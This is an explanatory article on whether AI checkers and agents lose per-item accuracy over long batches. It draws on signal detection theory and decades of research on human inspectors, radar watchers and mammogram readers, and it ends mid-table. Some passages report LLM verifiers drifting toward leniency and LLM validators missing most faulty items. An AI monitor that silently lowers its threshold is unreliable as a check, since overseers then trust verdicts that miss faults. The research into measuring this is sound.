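# Does accuracy per item fall when AI agents check long batches of work?

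## What it means for accuracy per item to fall

People increasingly use AI models to check large batches of work, such as bookkeeping records, exam answers, the requirements in a contract, or the steps another AI system took. Factories and hospitals have long used human inspectors in the same way, and researchers have studied those inspectors for about ninety years. One worry in both cases is that a checker may judge ten items well but judge the same items worse in a batch of several hundred.

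Suppose a company gives an AI agent 200 supplier records and asks it to compare each one with an official register and flag any that are wrong, all in one session. The company wants to know whether the agent will judge record 150 less reliably than it would judge the same record in a batch of ten.

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. It reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The prompt is the text a user gives the model, and the context is all the input the model has when it writes its next token, including its own earlier output. An agent is a language model that works in many steps and uses tools, such as a search function or a spreadsheet. Its trajectory is the record of those steps. An LLM judge is a large language model that grades or verifies work. An item is one thing to judge,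 here one record, and a batch is all the items a checker judges in one session or one prompt.

People put many items into one prompt mostly to save money, since every separate request repeats the same instructions. *Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites a study of social-science annotation by Pipal and colleagues in which batches of 25 to 100 items cut token costs by more than 80% and lowered accuracy by less than 2 points. But when a model writes its verdict on the twelfth item of 25, its context already contains the other 24 items and its own first eleven verdicts. Nothing in the design of these models keeps the twelfth verdict independent of those other items and verdicts. Xie and Alanwar call such independence separability.

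### Compounding

Long batches contain more mistakes than short ones even when per-item accuracy, the share of items that the checker judges correctly, stays the same. If per-item accuracy is 99% and errors are independent, the checker gets every item in a batch of 100 right with probability 0.99^100, or 36.6%. That probability is 13.4% for the 200 supplier records and 0.7% for 500 items.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned this arithmetic around and asked how long a task can get before the chance of a flawless run drops below some rate s. With constant accuracy p per step and no self-correction, the answer is roughly

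H = ln(s) / ln(p)

The chance of a flawless run falls below 50% after about 69 items at 99% accuracy per item, and after about 693 items at 99.9%. A difference of less than one percentage point, which is easy to miss in a small test, therefore makes a tenfold difference to the length of batch a checker has an even chance of finishing without an error.

Much of the evidence on long batches measures success on the whole batch rather than accuracy per item. In *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026) gave sixteen models up to 2,000 items in one prompt and counted a run as a success only if the final total was exactly right. At 2,000 items, the success rates were below 20%. Rates that low don't by themselves show that accuracy per item collapsed, because a model that got 99.92% of the items right and made no mistakes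 in adding would also succeed only about 20% of the time. Distinguishing the two cases requires item-by-item answers, which Chen and colleagues collected from twelve of the models. Among runs with at least one wrong item, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged about 5 wrong items and Grok 4 Fast about 117. Grok 4 Fast's average is far too high for a model with 99.92% accuracy per item.

The same problem affects the time horizon, a well-known measure of agents' progress. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes half the time, and it is read off a curve of success rate against task length. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that a sufficiently shallow curve is equally consistent with a risk of failure that falls, stays constant or rises during a task. This is because tasks differ in difficulty, and the easy ones keep the average success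 rate up at long lengths whatever happens within each task. Some analysts have read the curve's shape as evidence that the risk falls as a task goes on.

Scoring the same items at two lengths can show whether accuracy per item falls. Zhao gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, 100 chains of simple arithmetic, and ran each chain eight times with 24 steps and eight times with 48. The first 24 steps were identical. The model got all of those right in 697 of 800 short runs and in 573 of 800 long ones. Both figures cover the same 24 steps, so compounding cannot explain the gap. If the errors were spread evenly (they weren't quite), the gap would amount to a fall in accuracy from about 99.4% to 98.6% per step. The model was carrying out steps rather than checking records, but the same method applies to checking.

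### Misses, false alarms and the threshold

Per-item accuracy has its own weakness because it combines two kinds of mistake, misses and false alarms. The miss rate is the share of faulty items that the checker passes, and the hit rate is the share that it flags, so the two add up to one. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that it flags. How much each kind of mistake affects accuracy depends on prevalence, the share of items in the batch that are faulty.

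Signal detection theory, which took its modern form in the early 1950s, separates how well a checker can tell faulty items from sound ones from how readily it flags anything. It treats every item as producing some amount of evidence of a fault. Faulty items produce more on average, but the two ranges overlap, and the checker flags whatever exceeds its threshold. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the standard formulas:

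d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.90) is about 1.28 and z(0.05) is about −1.64. Discriminability, d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the average faulty item and the average sound one, and is 0 for a checker that cannot tell them apart. The decision threshold is c. A checker with c = 0 favours neither answer, and one with a positive c is reluctant to flag items.

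Take 1,000 items, 20 of them faulty, and put the same checker at two thresholds. The last row adds a checker that passes everything.

| Checker | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c | Misses | False alarms | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser threshold | 0.90 | 0.05 | 2.93 | 0.18 | 2 | 49 | 94.9% |
| Stricter threshold | 0.80 | 0.0185 | 2.93 | 0.62 | 4 | about 18 | 97.8% |
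| Flags nothing | 0 | 0 | – | – | 20 | 0 | 98.0% |

The stricter threshold doubles the misses but raises overall accuracy by almost three points, and the checker that does no work has the highest accuracy. This happens because 98% of the items are sound, so accuracy here mostly measures false alarms. The stricter threshold produces two more misses and about 31 fewer false alarms, so it is worse if one missed fault does more harm than about 15 false alarms.

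*LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tested whether a panel of language models could replace human judges in vetting BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs for testing grammar. About 5.5% of the pairs were faulty. The panel flagged 1.7% of all pairs and caught only 11% of the faulty ones. It still had high agreement with the human judges, but so would a validator that passed every pair.

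The distinction also matters when choosing a remedy. Stanislaw and Todorov note that quality-control inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, and that the usual cause is a change in threshold. Remedies that change the threshold would fail if the inspectors were instead losing their ability to see the faults. A threshold can also move without visible harm. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, followed experts through as many as 200 women's mammograms without a break, and found that false alarms fell while the share of cancers caught held steady. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues think a stricter threshold is a likely explanation.

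Language models' thresholds move too. Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, had three models check mathematical solutions, sometimes with a finished audit and repair of a different solution already in the context. The earlier audit and repair moved c towards flagging less in all 15 combinations of model and prompt wording, and 13 of those shifts remained significant after statistical correction. No change in d′ remained significant, although the test for d′ was only half as sensitive. Judged by the false-alarm rate alone, the models would have seemed more skilful. The result may not hold for every checker, because Mazaheri and Mazaheri chose models that respond to framing, and one of the two they screened out shifted towards flagging more.

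Signal detection theory can split a language model's performance into parts without assuming that the model weighs evidence as a person does. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) uses it this way and makes no claim about how the model works inside. The formulas do assume that both distributions of evidence are bell-shaped and equally wide. If they aren't, d′ can change when only the threshold has moved, so small differences in d′ deserve some caution.

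### What grows when a batch grows

A "longer batch" can differ from a shorter one in at least six ways, which tend to occur together. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run that was long in actions (98) and fairly long in time (22 minutes). Only two of those actions changed the outside world, renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person, and those were the ones that mattered. No single count would have captured the run's length. When agents check a batch, each of the six differences should produce its own pattern of accuracy.

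| What grows | Pattern to expect if this is the cause |
|---|---|
| Time on task | Detection falls with the minutes worked, whatever the number of items, and recovers after a rest. |
| Number of items | Accuracy falls with the count even if the total amount of text stays the same. Early items can suffer too, if the checker reads the whole batch before answering. |
| Length of text | Irrelevant padding hurts as much as extra items do. Ten long records fare as badly as a hundred short ones. |
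| Requirements per item | Accuracy falls even in a batch of one. Items with more requirements fare worse wherever they stand. |
| The checker's own past output | The first verdict is unaffected and later ones get worse. Correcting or deleting the earlier verdicts changes the result. |
| Rarity of faults | Misses rise and false alarms fall while d′ stays put. A short batch with equally rare faults shows the same thing. |

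When people detect less over a long watch, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement, the usual explanation is time on task. This is an unlikely cause for a language model, because its parameters stay fixed during a session and Xie and Alanwar treat its verdict as a function of the context, apart from some numerical noise. Waiting an hour with the same context should change nothing. If a model's accuracy appears to fall with time, the cause is presumably in one of the other rows.

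Errors also compound across the requirements within a single item. If an item has 20 requirements and the checker judges each one correctly 99% of the time, it gets the whole item right only 82% of the time. Rarity is on the list because faulty items are often rarer in long batches. A batch of ten records is often made up of records that somebody already suspected, whereas a batch of 1,000 is the whole ledger.

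A few experiments have separated some of these possible causes. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running sum over many turns, and replaced each model's earlier answers with a history that contained a chosen share of errors. Even with an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting value, which suggests that length matters. Accuracy dropped further as the share of errors rose, which suggests that the model's own past output matters too. Chen and colleagues kept the number of items fixed and more than doubled the text per item with filler, and success rates hardly changed. This suggests that the number of items matters more than the length of the text, at least for the simple items they used.

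*On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (2026) also provides evidence that the number of items matters. It used only tasks that a model had solved alone in all three attempts. Accuracy on those tasks fell when 3 to 20 of them shared a prompt, except on two datasets that need little reasoning. The proposed cause is that the model divides its thinking poorly among the tasks. If so, accuracy on easy items should fall little, and a test on easy items would miss the problem.

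Zhao's results are harder to interpret. In one experiment, lengthening the lists of numbers in the prompt from 24 entries to 48 lowered accuracy on the first 24 steps by 11.5 percentage points. Asking for 24 more answers while keeping the lists the same length lowered it by only 1.3 points. On a second model, the longer lists accounted for about half of the effect. But a longer list adds both text and entries to keep track of, and the experiment does not separate the effects of the two.

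Records of ordinary agent runs are weaker evidence than any of these, because errors also make runs longer. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* points out that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. Long runs would then contain more errors even if length did not reduce accuracy, so a fair test has to fix the length in advance.

Measuring d′ also requires many faults. If 2% of the 200 supplier records are wrong, the batch has four faults, and the hit rate can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. At 100% the formula for d′ breaks down, because z(1) is infinite. Stanislaw and Todorov describe the common fix, which replaces a rate of 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, or 0.875 when n is four. The resulting d′ is still a poor measurement because it rests on only four faults. The first fifty records and the last fifty would each contain about one fault, so anyone who wants to see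 a fall in the hit rate has to pool many batches or plant faults.

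## How often human inspectors miss faults

Human inspectors miss about one faulty item in five on average, and many more when the faults are hard to see. A high miss rate late in a long batch therefore doesn't show by itself that accuracy has fallen. An inspector who passes a quarter of the faulty parts in the last hour of a shift has become less accurate only if they passed a smaller share in the first hour.

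### Miss rates in factories

Published work on inspectors' errors goes back at least to 1935, when the engineer Joseph Juran wrote an article about them. Lean Journey's blog post *100% Final Inspection is Not 100% Accurate* credits Juran with the estimate that inspecting every item is about 87% accurate. That figure is second-hand, and it doesn't separate misses from false alarms.

*The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century* (See, Drury and colleagues, 2017) gives 20% to 30% as the typical error rate for inspection. It puts the minimum at about 1 error in 1,000, but that figure, from Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (1980, revised 1983), applies mainly to very simple accept-or-reject tasks, and most inspection is more complicated. Judi See had also arrived at 20% to 30% in *Visual inspection* (2012), a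 Sandia National Laboratories review of research since the 1950s. According to *Visual Inspection Reliability Study* (See, 2014), the review also found that misses are more common than false alarms, that inspectors differ a lot from one another, and that there is no defect that all of them detect.

Inspectors in some factories do much worse. *Strategies for Improving Visual Inspection Performance* (Purswell and Hoag, 1974) cites one study in which inspectors caught 27% to 38% of the faults and another in which they caught 32% to 65%. *The Illusion Of Quality* (Scazzero and Longenecker) reports that inspectors at an electronics company accepted a high proportion of electrical connections that they should have rejected.

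Schoonard, Gould and Miller (1973), in *Studies of Visual Inspection*, measured misses and false alarms separately at IBM. Nine women with at least six months' experience examined computer chips through a microscope and pressed a button to accept or reject each one. At their normal pace, a few seconds per chip, they judged 198 chips in each of four half-day sessions. About 18% of the chips had visible faults. The inspectors passed 23% of the faulty chips and rejected 2% of the sound ones. Borderline chips accounted for part of the miss rate. The researchers had marked 27 of their 990 chips as doubtful before the experiment, and without those the miss rate was 16.5%.

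*Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts* (See, 2015) reports a later, larger experiment in the US nuclear weapons complex, where nobody had measured the reliability of visual inspection before. In it, 82 inspectors checked 140 small foil tabs for eight kinds of defect. The tabs came from components that matter for both detonation and safety. According to the study plan, every inspector had done such work for at least a year and trained to 90% accuracy before starting. The inspectors took about a minute per tab, and for each one they gave a verdict, listed any defects and rated their confidence.

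The inspectors rejected 85% of the faulty tabs, slightly more than the industry average of 80%. They also rejected 35% of the sound ones, which is an unusually high scrap rate. In the preliminary data, accuracy ranged from about 10% for some types of defect to about 90% for others.

The experiment also tested whether second opinions on only the doubtful parts could fix most errors, which would save a factory from inspecting everything twice. After 100 tabs, each inspector received 40 more that an earlier inspector had judged with low or medium confidence. In the final results, See found this neither an effective nor an efficient way to raise overall accuracy, although early data had suggested that it might work. Such a scheme cannot correct mistakes that the first inspector made confidently, because those parts are not inspected again.

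The foil-tab inspectors caught 85% of faults and the chip inspectors caught 77%. In signal detection theory, d′ measures how well inspectors tell faulty items from sound ones, and a lower threshold c means they reject items more readily. The chip inspectors' rates correspond to a d′ of about 2.7 and a c of about 0.6, and the foil-tab inspectors' rates to a d′ of about 1.4 and a c of about −0.3. The foil-tab inspectors therefore caught more faults because they were readier to reject items, although they were much less able to tell faulty items from sound ones. The products were different, so these figures don't show which group was more skilled. A low threshold may also be sensible when the part goes into a nuclear weapon.

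### Searching and deciding

An inspector can miss a fault by never looking at it, or by looking at it and judging it acceptable. In the 1970s the industrial engineer Colin Drury built a model of inspection on this distinction, which Embrey (1976), in *Signal Detection Theory in the Analysis and Optimisation of Industrial Inspection Tasks*, describes. The inspector first searches the item until something suspicious turns up or the time runs out. If time runs out, the item passes. If something turns up, the inspector decides whether it is bad enough to reject, and this is the step to which signal detection theory applies. The hit rate is then a product:

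hit rate = (chance of finding the fault in time) × (chance of rejecting it once found)

The effect of time per item depends on how people search. Embrey cites experiments by Bloomfield in which even practised searchers' behaviour fitted a random search better than a systematic sweep. In a random search, the chance of having found a fault after t seconds is 1 − e^(−t/T), where T is the average time needed to find it. Suppose T is 2 seconds and the inspector rejects 90% of the faults found. The hit rate is then 57% with 2 seconds per item, 78% with 4 and 86% with 6, and it never rises above 90% however long the inspector looks.

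False alarms also depend on search. An inspector can wrongly reject a sound item only after noticing a harmless mark on it, so more time per item should produce more false alarms as well as more hits. Drury found this pattern in studies of coins, glass bottles, food products and sheet glass. See and colleagues report that the correlation between the model's predictions and the observed hits and false alarms was above 0.8 in 10 of 11 data sets.

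The IBM experiments give a more detailed test, because Schoonard and colleagues also had the same nine inspectors work at other speeds. The table shows the percentage of faulty chips the inspectors passed. The "slower" column averages three conditions in which they had 1.5, 2 and 3 times their normal time per chip.

| Kind of fault | Twice normal speed | Normal speed | Slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little clearance at the chip's edge | 5.0 | 6.4 | 3.6 |
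| Mechanical damage | 23.0 | 18.8 | 13.2 |
| Undersized, missing or misplaced solder bumps | 23.3 | 24.1 | 18.0 |
| Flaws in the coating | 51.8 | 40.2 | 30.2 |
| Features that touch or are too narrow | 86.4 | 56.0 | 45.0 |
| All faulty chips | 29.6 | 23.2 | 17.0 |
| *False alarms on sound chips* | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2.6 |

Features that touched or were too narrow were hard to spot but needed little judgement once found. When the inspectors had to hurry, their miss rate on these faults rose from 56% to 86%. Hurrying made no difference for the solder bumps, which were mainly a problem of judgement. These results are roughly as expected if hurrying shortens the search but doesn't affect the decision.

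Inspectors did better with 50% more time, but tripling the time brought essentially no further improvement. Even at the slower speeds, they passed 45% of the chips with touching or narrow features, so some of these faults must have been hard to see however long they looked.

Errors in the decision stage can be systematic, and more time does not fix systematic errors. The rule for judging solder bumps was based on lost volume. In an informal demonstration, Schoonard and colleagues gave nine people photographs of borderline bumps and found that they judged by diameter, without allowing for how much faster volume shrinks. A bump that is 20% narrower has lost about half its volume. They accepted 86% of the photographs that showed faulty chips, although judging from photographs may have inflated the figure.

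The two-stage model also makes d′ and c harder to interpret, because an incomplete search can look like a change in threshold. From the slower speeds to double speed, the overall figures in the table imply that c rose from about 0.5 to 0.8, while d′ fell only from 2.9 to 2.6. The rise in c may reflect less time to look rather than greater reluctance to reject chips, and these two problems have different remedies. The exact split between c and d′ is uncertain because the changes in false alarms were too small to be statistically significant.

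Hurrying a given inspector causes misses, but people who naturally work fast may just be good at inspection. In a smaller IBM experiment, the two most accurate of five inspectors were also the two fastest. The Flight Safety Foundation (1996) describes a study by Thackray of simulated aircraft inspections that found no relationship between speed and accuracy.

For a language model, the closest equivalent to an inspector's time per item is probably the amount of reasoning it writes about each item. *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* proposed that models divide their thinking poorly among tasks that share a prompt. If they do, a long batch could affect a model somewhat as a faster conveyor belt affects an inspector, and the model would start to miss the hard-to-find faults first.

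### Lots, samples and inspector error

Manufacturers have long thought about batch size, but mostly to limit how many items they inspect rather than to keep inspectors accurate. Looking at every item is expensive, and some tests destroy the item, so factories group their output into lots and inspect a sample from each. A simple sampling plan has three numbers: the lot size N, the sample size n and the acceptance number c (unrelated to the threshold c). The inspector checks n items and accepts the lot if at most c of them are faulty.

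*Single Sampling and Double Inspection Tables*, which Dodge and Romig published in 1941, set out such plans for the Bell telephone system. The plans require a "screening" inspection whenever quality falls below an acceptable level. Bigger lots generally call for bigger samples, though not in proportion. The textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans* explains that a plan separates good lots from bad ones more sharply as the sampled share of the lot grows, and that inspecting every item would separate them perfectly.

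That last claim assumes an inspector who makes no mistakes. The thesis *An investigation of the effects of two types of inspector error* points out that inspection procedures generally disregard the human element. With a fallible inspector, the share of items that appear faulty differs from the true share p:

p′ = p(1 − miss rate) + (1 − p)(false-alarm rate)

Suppose 2% of a lot is faulty and the inspectors miss 23% of faults and wrongly reject 2% of sound items, which are the rounded IBM rates. The lot then appears to be 3.5% faulty (p′ = 0.02 × 0.77 + 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.035), and more than half of the rejected items are sound. With the foil-tab inspectors' rates, the same lot would appear to be 36% faulty.

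Errors of this size can change decisions about whole lots. Under a plan that samples 100 items and tolerates up to four faulty ones, a perfect inspector would accept the 2% lot about 95% of the time, and an inspector with the IBM rates would accept it about 73% of the time. Wallack and Adams (1970), in *A Comparison of Inspector Performance Measures*, likewise concluded from experimental data that inspector error can make a plan stricter than its designers intended. In very bad lots, inspector error has the opposite effect. With the IBM rates, p′ drops below p once more than 8% of items are faulty, because missed faults then outnumber false alarms.

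The formula works for any checker. If four of the 200 supplier records are wrong, a model with the IBM inspectors' error rates would flag about seven records, three of them wrong and four correct. Someone who knew both error rates could also use the formula to estimate the number of wrong records from the number flagged.

Misses also mean that inspectors have to sample more items. Purswell and Hoag worked through a case, based partly on real factory data, in which an inspector catches 85% of faults in the first half-hour of each work period and 60% after that. To compensate, the inspector has to sample 293 items per lot in the first half-hour and 415 afterwards. Their figures imply that a perfect inspector would need only about 249, since the required sample is inversely proportional to the share of faults caught. The larger samples reduce the number of lots inspected per shift from 21.7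 to 14.5. The calculation ignores false alarms, which would add further costs.

All of these calculations take the inspector's error rates as inputs. A larger lot may require a larger sample, but sampling theory does not predict whether an inspector judges the 400th item as accurately as the 40th.

### How many items at a time

Direct evidence on that question is thin. The closest study, by Schoonard and colleagues, found no change in accuracy within a half-day session or over the four half-days. Each session also included chips at the other speeds, so the inspectors looked at 990 chips per half-day. This is decent evidence against a steep decline, at least for experienced inspectors and a task where nearly one item in five is faulty. But the study compared early chips with late ones, and no inspector saw the same chips in both a short batch and a long one, which is how Zhao tested a model's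 arithmetic.

The evidence is better on how the number of things to check within one item affects accuracy. Embrey describes a 1966 study by Harris of ten pieces of equipment, in which inspectors found fewer of the defects in equipment with more parts. In 1975, McFarling and Heimstra found that inspectors took longer and caught fewer defects on printed circuit boards with more circuitry. Incomplete search is probably part of the explanation, but the effect persisted when inspectors set their own pace, so Embrey suspected that perception played a part too. People who interpret images also often become much worse at finding further faults in an image after finding the first.

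Swain and Guttmann estimate that workers following written procedures in nuclear plants have a 0.003 chance of skipping any given step when the list has up to ten steps, and a 0.01 chance when it is longer. If the workers tick off each step, the figures are 0.001 and 0.003. A long list therefore roughly triples the estimated error rate per step. The estimates rest partly on Swain and Guttmann's own observations at plants, and the uncertainty ranges for short and long lists overlap. These figures also cover forgetting to do something rather than misjudging it.

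Swain and Guttmann also estimated that a worker on an inspection round who ticks off each item while looking at it has a 1% chance of failing to notice that an item is in the wrong state. They put the chance at 10% for a worker who looks at several items and then ticks them all off. They assumed that workers misuse checklists in this way half the time, which some reviewers of the handbook thought was too optimistic. A model that receives 200 records in one prompt also reads all of them before it writes its first verdict, but the comparison may not hold because the model, unlike the worker, can still refer to every record as it writes.

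It is hard to get cleaner evidence than this from people. The number of items in a session is the pace multiplied by the session length, so an experimenter who doubles the number must either double the session length or halve the time for each item. Halving the time per item cuts the search short, while doubling the session length adds any effect of prolonged work on attention. Most industrial studies have varied the session length, the pace or the share of faulty items, and have not controlled the number of items separately.

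## Time on task and the vigilance decrement

Session length has its own large literature, which began with a problem in the Second World War. British airborne radar observers searching for German submarines over the Bay of Biscay missed more of the blips on their screens the longer a patrol lasted, although they were well trained and had obvious reasons to pay attention. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) recount in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* that the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned in 1943 to find out why.

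### Mackworth's clock

Mackworth replaced the radar screen with a blank clock face. *Vigilance* (See, 2014) describes a black pointer that moved around the face in 0.3-inch steps, one per second. Occasionally it jumped 0.6 inches, and the participant had to press a key. According to Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, there were 12 of these double jumps in 20 minutes, so about one movement in a hundred was a target. If each movement counts as an item, a two-hour watch contains 7,200 items.

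Detections dropped sharply from the first half-hour to the second and then declined more slowly. The National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection* gives the drop as about 10% after 30 minutes. In later experiments with other tasks, the decline was typically complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

Mackworth also tried interrupting the watch. Participants who took a half-hour break after the first half-hour recovered completely. Others had to listen for a telephone while they watched the clock, which worsened their overall performance, but they improved sharply when, after an hour, a caller urged them to try harder. Warning participants to expect more double jumps at a particular time made no difference.

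### Fast tasks and remembered standards

The decrement can be larger when the event rate (the number of items of any kind that appear per minute) is high, or when the observer has to compare each item with a standard held in memory. Psychologists call a task that relies on memory in this way successive. For example, a listener has to remember the usual loudness of a tone to judge whether a new one is louder. In a simultaneous task, the observer can compare things directly, as when judging which of two lights is dimmer.

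The National Academies chapter cites experiments in which people did worse at higher event rates even though the share of targets was held constant. Targets often become a smaller share of the items as the event rate rises, but that can't explain the worse performance in these experiments.

Raja Parasuraman tested both features in a 1979 experiment, which Klein and Feltmate (2025) describe in *The vigilance decrement*, their review of 75 years of research. Participants listened to 15 or 30 sounds a minute for 45 minutes. In the simultaneous task the target was a tone inside a burst of noise, and in the successive task it was a tone slightly louder than the others. The hit rate and the false-alarm rate fell in all four combinations of rate and task, but discriminability, d′, fell only when the task was both fast and successive. Parasuraman had found the same pattern in earlier studies, where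 "fast" meant an item about every 2.5 seconds or faster. A factory inspector who compares each passing part with a remembered specification is doing a successive task, often at a fast rate.

### Discriminability or threshold

Parasuraman was trying to settle a dispute that had begun in 1963. That year Broadbent and Gregory reported that people's thresholds became stricter during a watch while d′ stayed the same, and J. Mackworth and Taylor reported that d′ fell. In the 1970s John Swets, who helped develop signal detection theory, reviewed the later evidence and concluded that a stricter threshold almost always explained part of the fall in detections and often explained all of it. When d′ fell significantly, it fell by about 20%.

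However, a 1995 meta-analysis by See, Howe, Warm and Dember found that in the great majority of experimental conditions, participants became worse at telling targets from other items between the first and last periods of the watch. It covered 138 conditions from 42 studies published between 1980 and 1992. The average effect size was 0.71, measured against the random variation within each experiment, so it does not translate directly into a number of missed targets.

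The results only partly supported Parasuraman's rule. For simple sensory targets, such as a change in brightness, the average effect in successive tasks was 0.38 at low event rates and 0.72 at high ones, which fits the rule. But simultaneous tasks, which should have shown little or no loss, averaged 0.91 at low rates (based on only seven conditions) and 0.74 at high ones.

Thomson and colleagues later argued that many of these losses could be artefacts, because participants in modern vigilance tasks make so few false alarms that the rate can hardly fall. Suppose a checker's true d′ stays at 3.0 while the threshold c rises from 0.8 in the first half of a session to 1.2 in the second. The hit rate falls from 76% to 62%, and the false-alarm rate from 1.1% to 0.3%. If each half has only 50 sound items, the most likely result is no false alarms in either half. The usual correction replaces both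 zero rates with 0.5/50, or 1%. Measured d′ then falls from about 3.0 to 2.6, although only the threshold has changed.

Thomson and colleagues tested this idea by having people watch a stream of words for the names of four-legged animals. For one group, they mixed in the names of other animals, which were easy enough to mistake for targets that they caused false alarms. Across all the words, d′ appeared to fall. When they compared only the targets with these similar words, the threshold still became stricter but d′ no longer fell. Other researchers have objected that this work ignores much of the literature. Klein and Feltmate agree, and they think it would be a mistake to conclude that d′ never falls.

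Lapses of attention also complicate the measurement. A person who daydreams through part of the last half-hour reports nothing during that time, so hits and false alarms both fall. In the formulas, this can look like a stricter threshold and a lower d′, even if the person judges normally when paying attention.

In the conference poster *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026) dealt with lapses by requiring an answer to every item. Participants watched a continuous stream of images and judged whether each one stayed on the screen for a short time (1.64 seconds) or a long time (2.04 seconds). One image in ten stayed for the long time. The main result was that c rose over the session while d′ showed no significant change. Participants also failed to answer more often as the session went on, but this did not account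 for the main result. The task was fast and seems to require a remembered standard, so Parasuraman's rule would have allowed for a fall in d′.

The evidence that the threshold becomes stricter is therefore much more consistent than the evidence that discriminability falls. Discriminability probably does fall in some tasks, but in fewer than the 1995 meta-analysis suggested.

### Too much work or too little

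Theories of the decrement disagree about whether vigilance tasks are too demanding or not demanding enough. According to overload theories, constant monitoring uses up limited mental resources faster than people can replenish them. If so, harder tasks and lack of sleep should both make the decline steeper, and experiments have found both effects.

People also find monitoring hard work. They give vigilance tasks high scores on a standard questionnaire about mental workload (Grier, 2003). These scores are generally higher than those for mental arithmetic or grammatical reasoning, according to the National Academies chapter. The chapter also cites a study in which self-reported fatigue rose by 120% over a 40-minute watch.

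According to underload theories, the task is so monotonous that people get bored and stop engaging with it, and their minds wander. If so, a more varied or demanding task should produce a smaller decline, and people should report more unrelated thoughts as the watch goes on. Some experiments support these predictions too.

Conflicting results from experiments on complex displays make it hard to choose between the theories. In 1963 Jerison had observers monitor three displays at once, and their performance declined from the first signal. In the same decade Adams and colleagues had observers monitor 6 to 36 signal sources for several hours and found little or no decline. These observers missed many signals, but about as many at the start as at the end.

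Some researchers combine the two ideas and expect the smallest decrement at a moderate workload. One experiment found this, but it does not always replicate. Others think resources stay constant but people gradually lose control over where they direct them. In the opportunity-cost model, people keep weighing the task against other things they could be doing, not necessarily consciously. This would help explain why rewards improve performance, although Hemmerich and colleagues report that the improvement is brief.

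Recent experiments haven't settled what causes the vigilance decrement. In *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*, participants did a driving-based tracking task and a detection task at the same time for about 12 minutes. The results were compatible with overload, underload and opportunity-cost models. Klein and Feltmate doubt that any single explanation covers every case, and suspect that several causes often act at once.

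### Experts reading mammograms

Nearly all of this research comes from laboratories. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues counted 608 studies of the vigilance decrement in a medical database but found only four earlier ones in real workplaces. One was a brief wartime report on radar operators, which found a decline after 30 to 45 minutes but did not give the number of operators. A later study of 16 radar operators found no decline, and neither did a comparison of shorter and longer sessions in airport baggage screening. The fourth was a large Norwegian study of breast screening.

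Taylor-Phillips and colleagues studied records from 46 English breast-screening centres, where 360 experts examined the mammograms of 1,069,566 women. About 1% of the women had cancer detected at screening or through symptoms in the following three years. The experts worked at their own speed and mostly chose their own breaks. The researchers counted any gap of at least 20 minutes between decisions as a break, and followed the experts through up to 200 cases after each one.

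The cancer detection rate did not change significantly over the 200 cases, but the share of women the experts wanted to recall for further tests fell from 4.66% at the start to 3.99% at the 40th case, 3.69% at the 100th and 3.24% at the 200th. Because most recalled women do not have cancer, the lower recall rate mainly meant fewer false alarms. In a programme that screens two million women a year, the difference between the first and last recall rates would be 28,400 recalls a year. The experts also sped up, from an average of 73.7 seconds per case to 55.1.

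Breaks partly reversed the change. The experts' recall rate started at about 5% after at least eight hours away, and at about 4.7% when the researchers also counted sessions that followed shorter breaks. In both cases the rate then fell again. An earlier study at one English centre, *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms* (Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues, 2012), found a higher recall rate in the first ten cases after a break than in the next ten, but it was too small to show whether cancer detection changed.

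The data came from a randomised trial in which, for about half the women, two experts read the same cases in opposite orders. Recall rates and reading times fell in both orders, which suggests that recalls did not fall because easier cases came later. The pattern also appeared within sessions of every length, so it does not seem to have arisen because the experts who worked in long sessions were faster and recalled fewer women. It remained whether or not the analysis included cases that experts had read out of order.

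These checks don't rule out every effect of letting experts choose their own breaks. An expert who feels tired can stop, so the data don't include how well they would have done if they had continued. The results are good evidence about experts who choose when to rest, but weaker evidence about people who have to keep going.

Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, found a somewhat different pattern in Norway. They studied 148 radiologists' 2.9 million readings of mammograms from 610,104 women. Between the 10th and 100th positions in a batch, correctly flagged cancers fell from 4.0 to 3.8 per 1,000 readings, and false positives fell from 5.4% to 4.6% of readings. Median reading time also fell, from 35 seconds at the 10th case to 23 seconds at the 150th.

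Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that thresholds became stricter in both countries but that this led to more missed cancers in Norway than in England. A stricter threshold first excludes the women with the weakest signs of cancer, so readers who recall many women on very slight evidence can become stricter without missing many more cancers. English readers also took longer over each case, so they may have had more time to spare. The comparison is uncertain because the two countries differ in their populations and screening intervals.

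Backmann and colleagues' estimates fit the idea of a stricter threshold well. The last two columns of the table show the values calculated from their hit and false-alarm rates using the standard formulas.

| Position in batch | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
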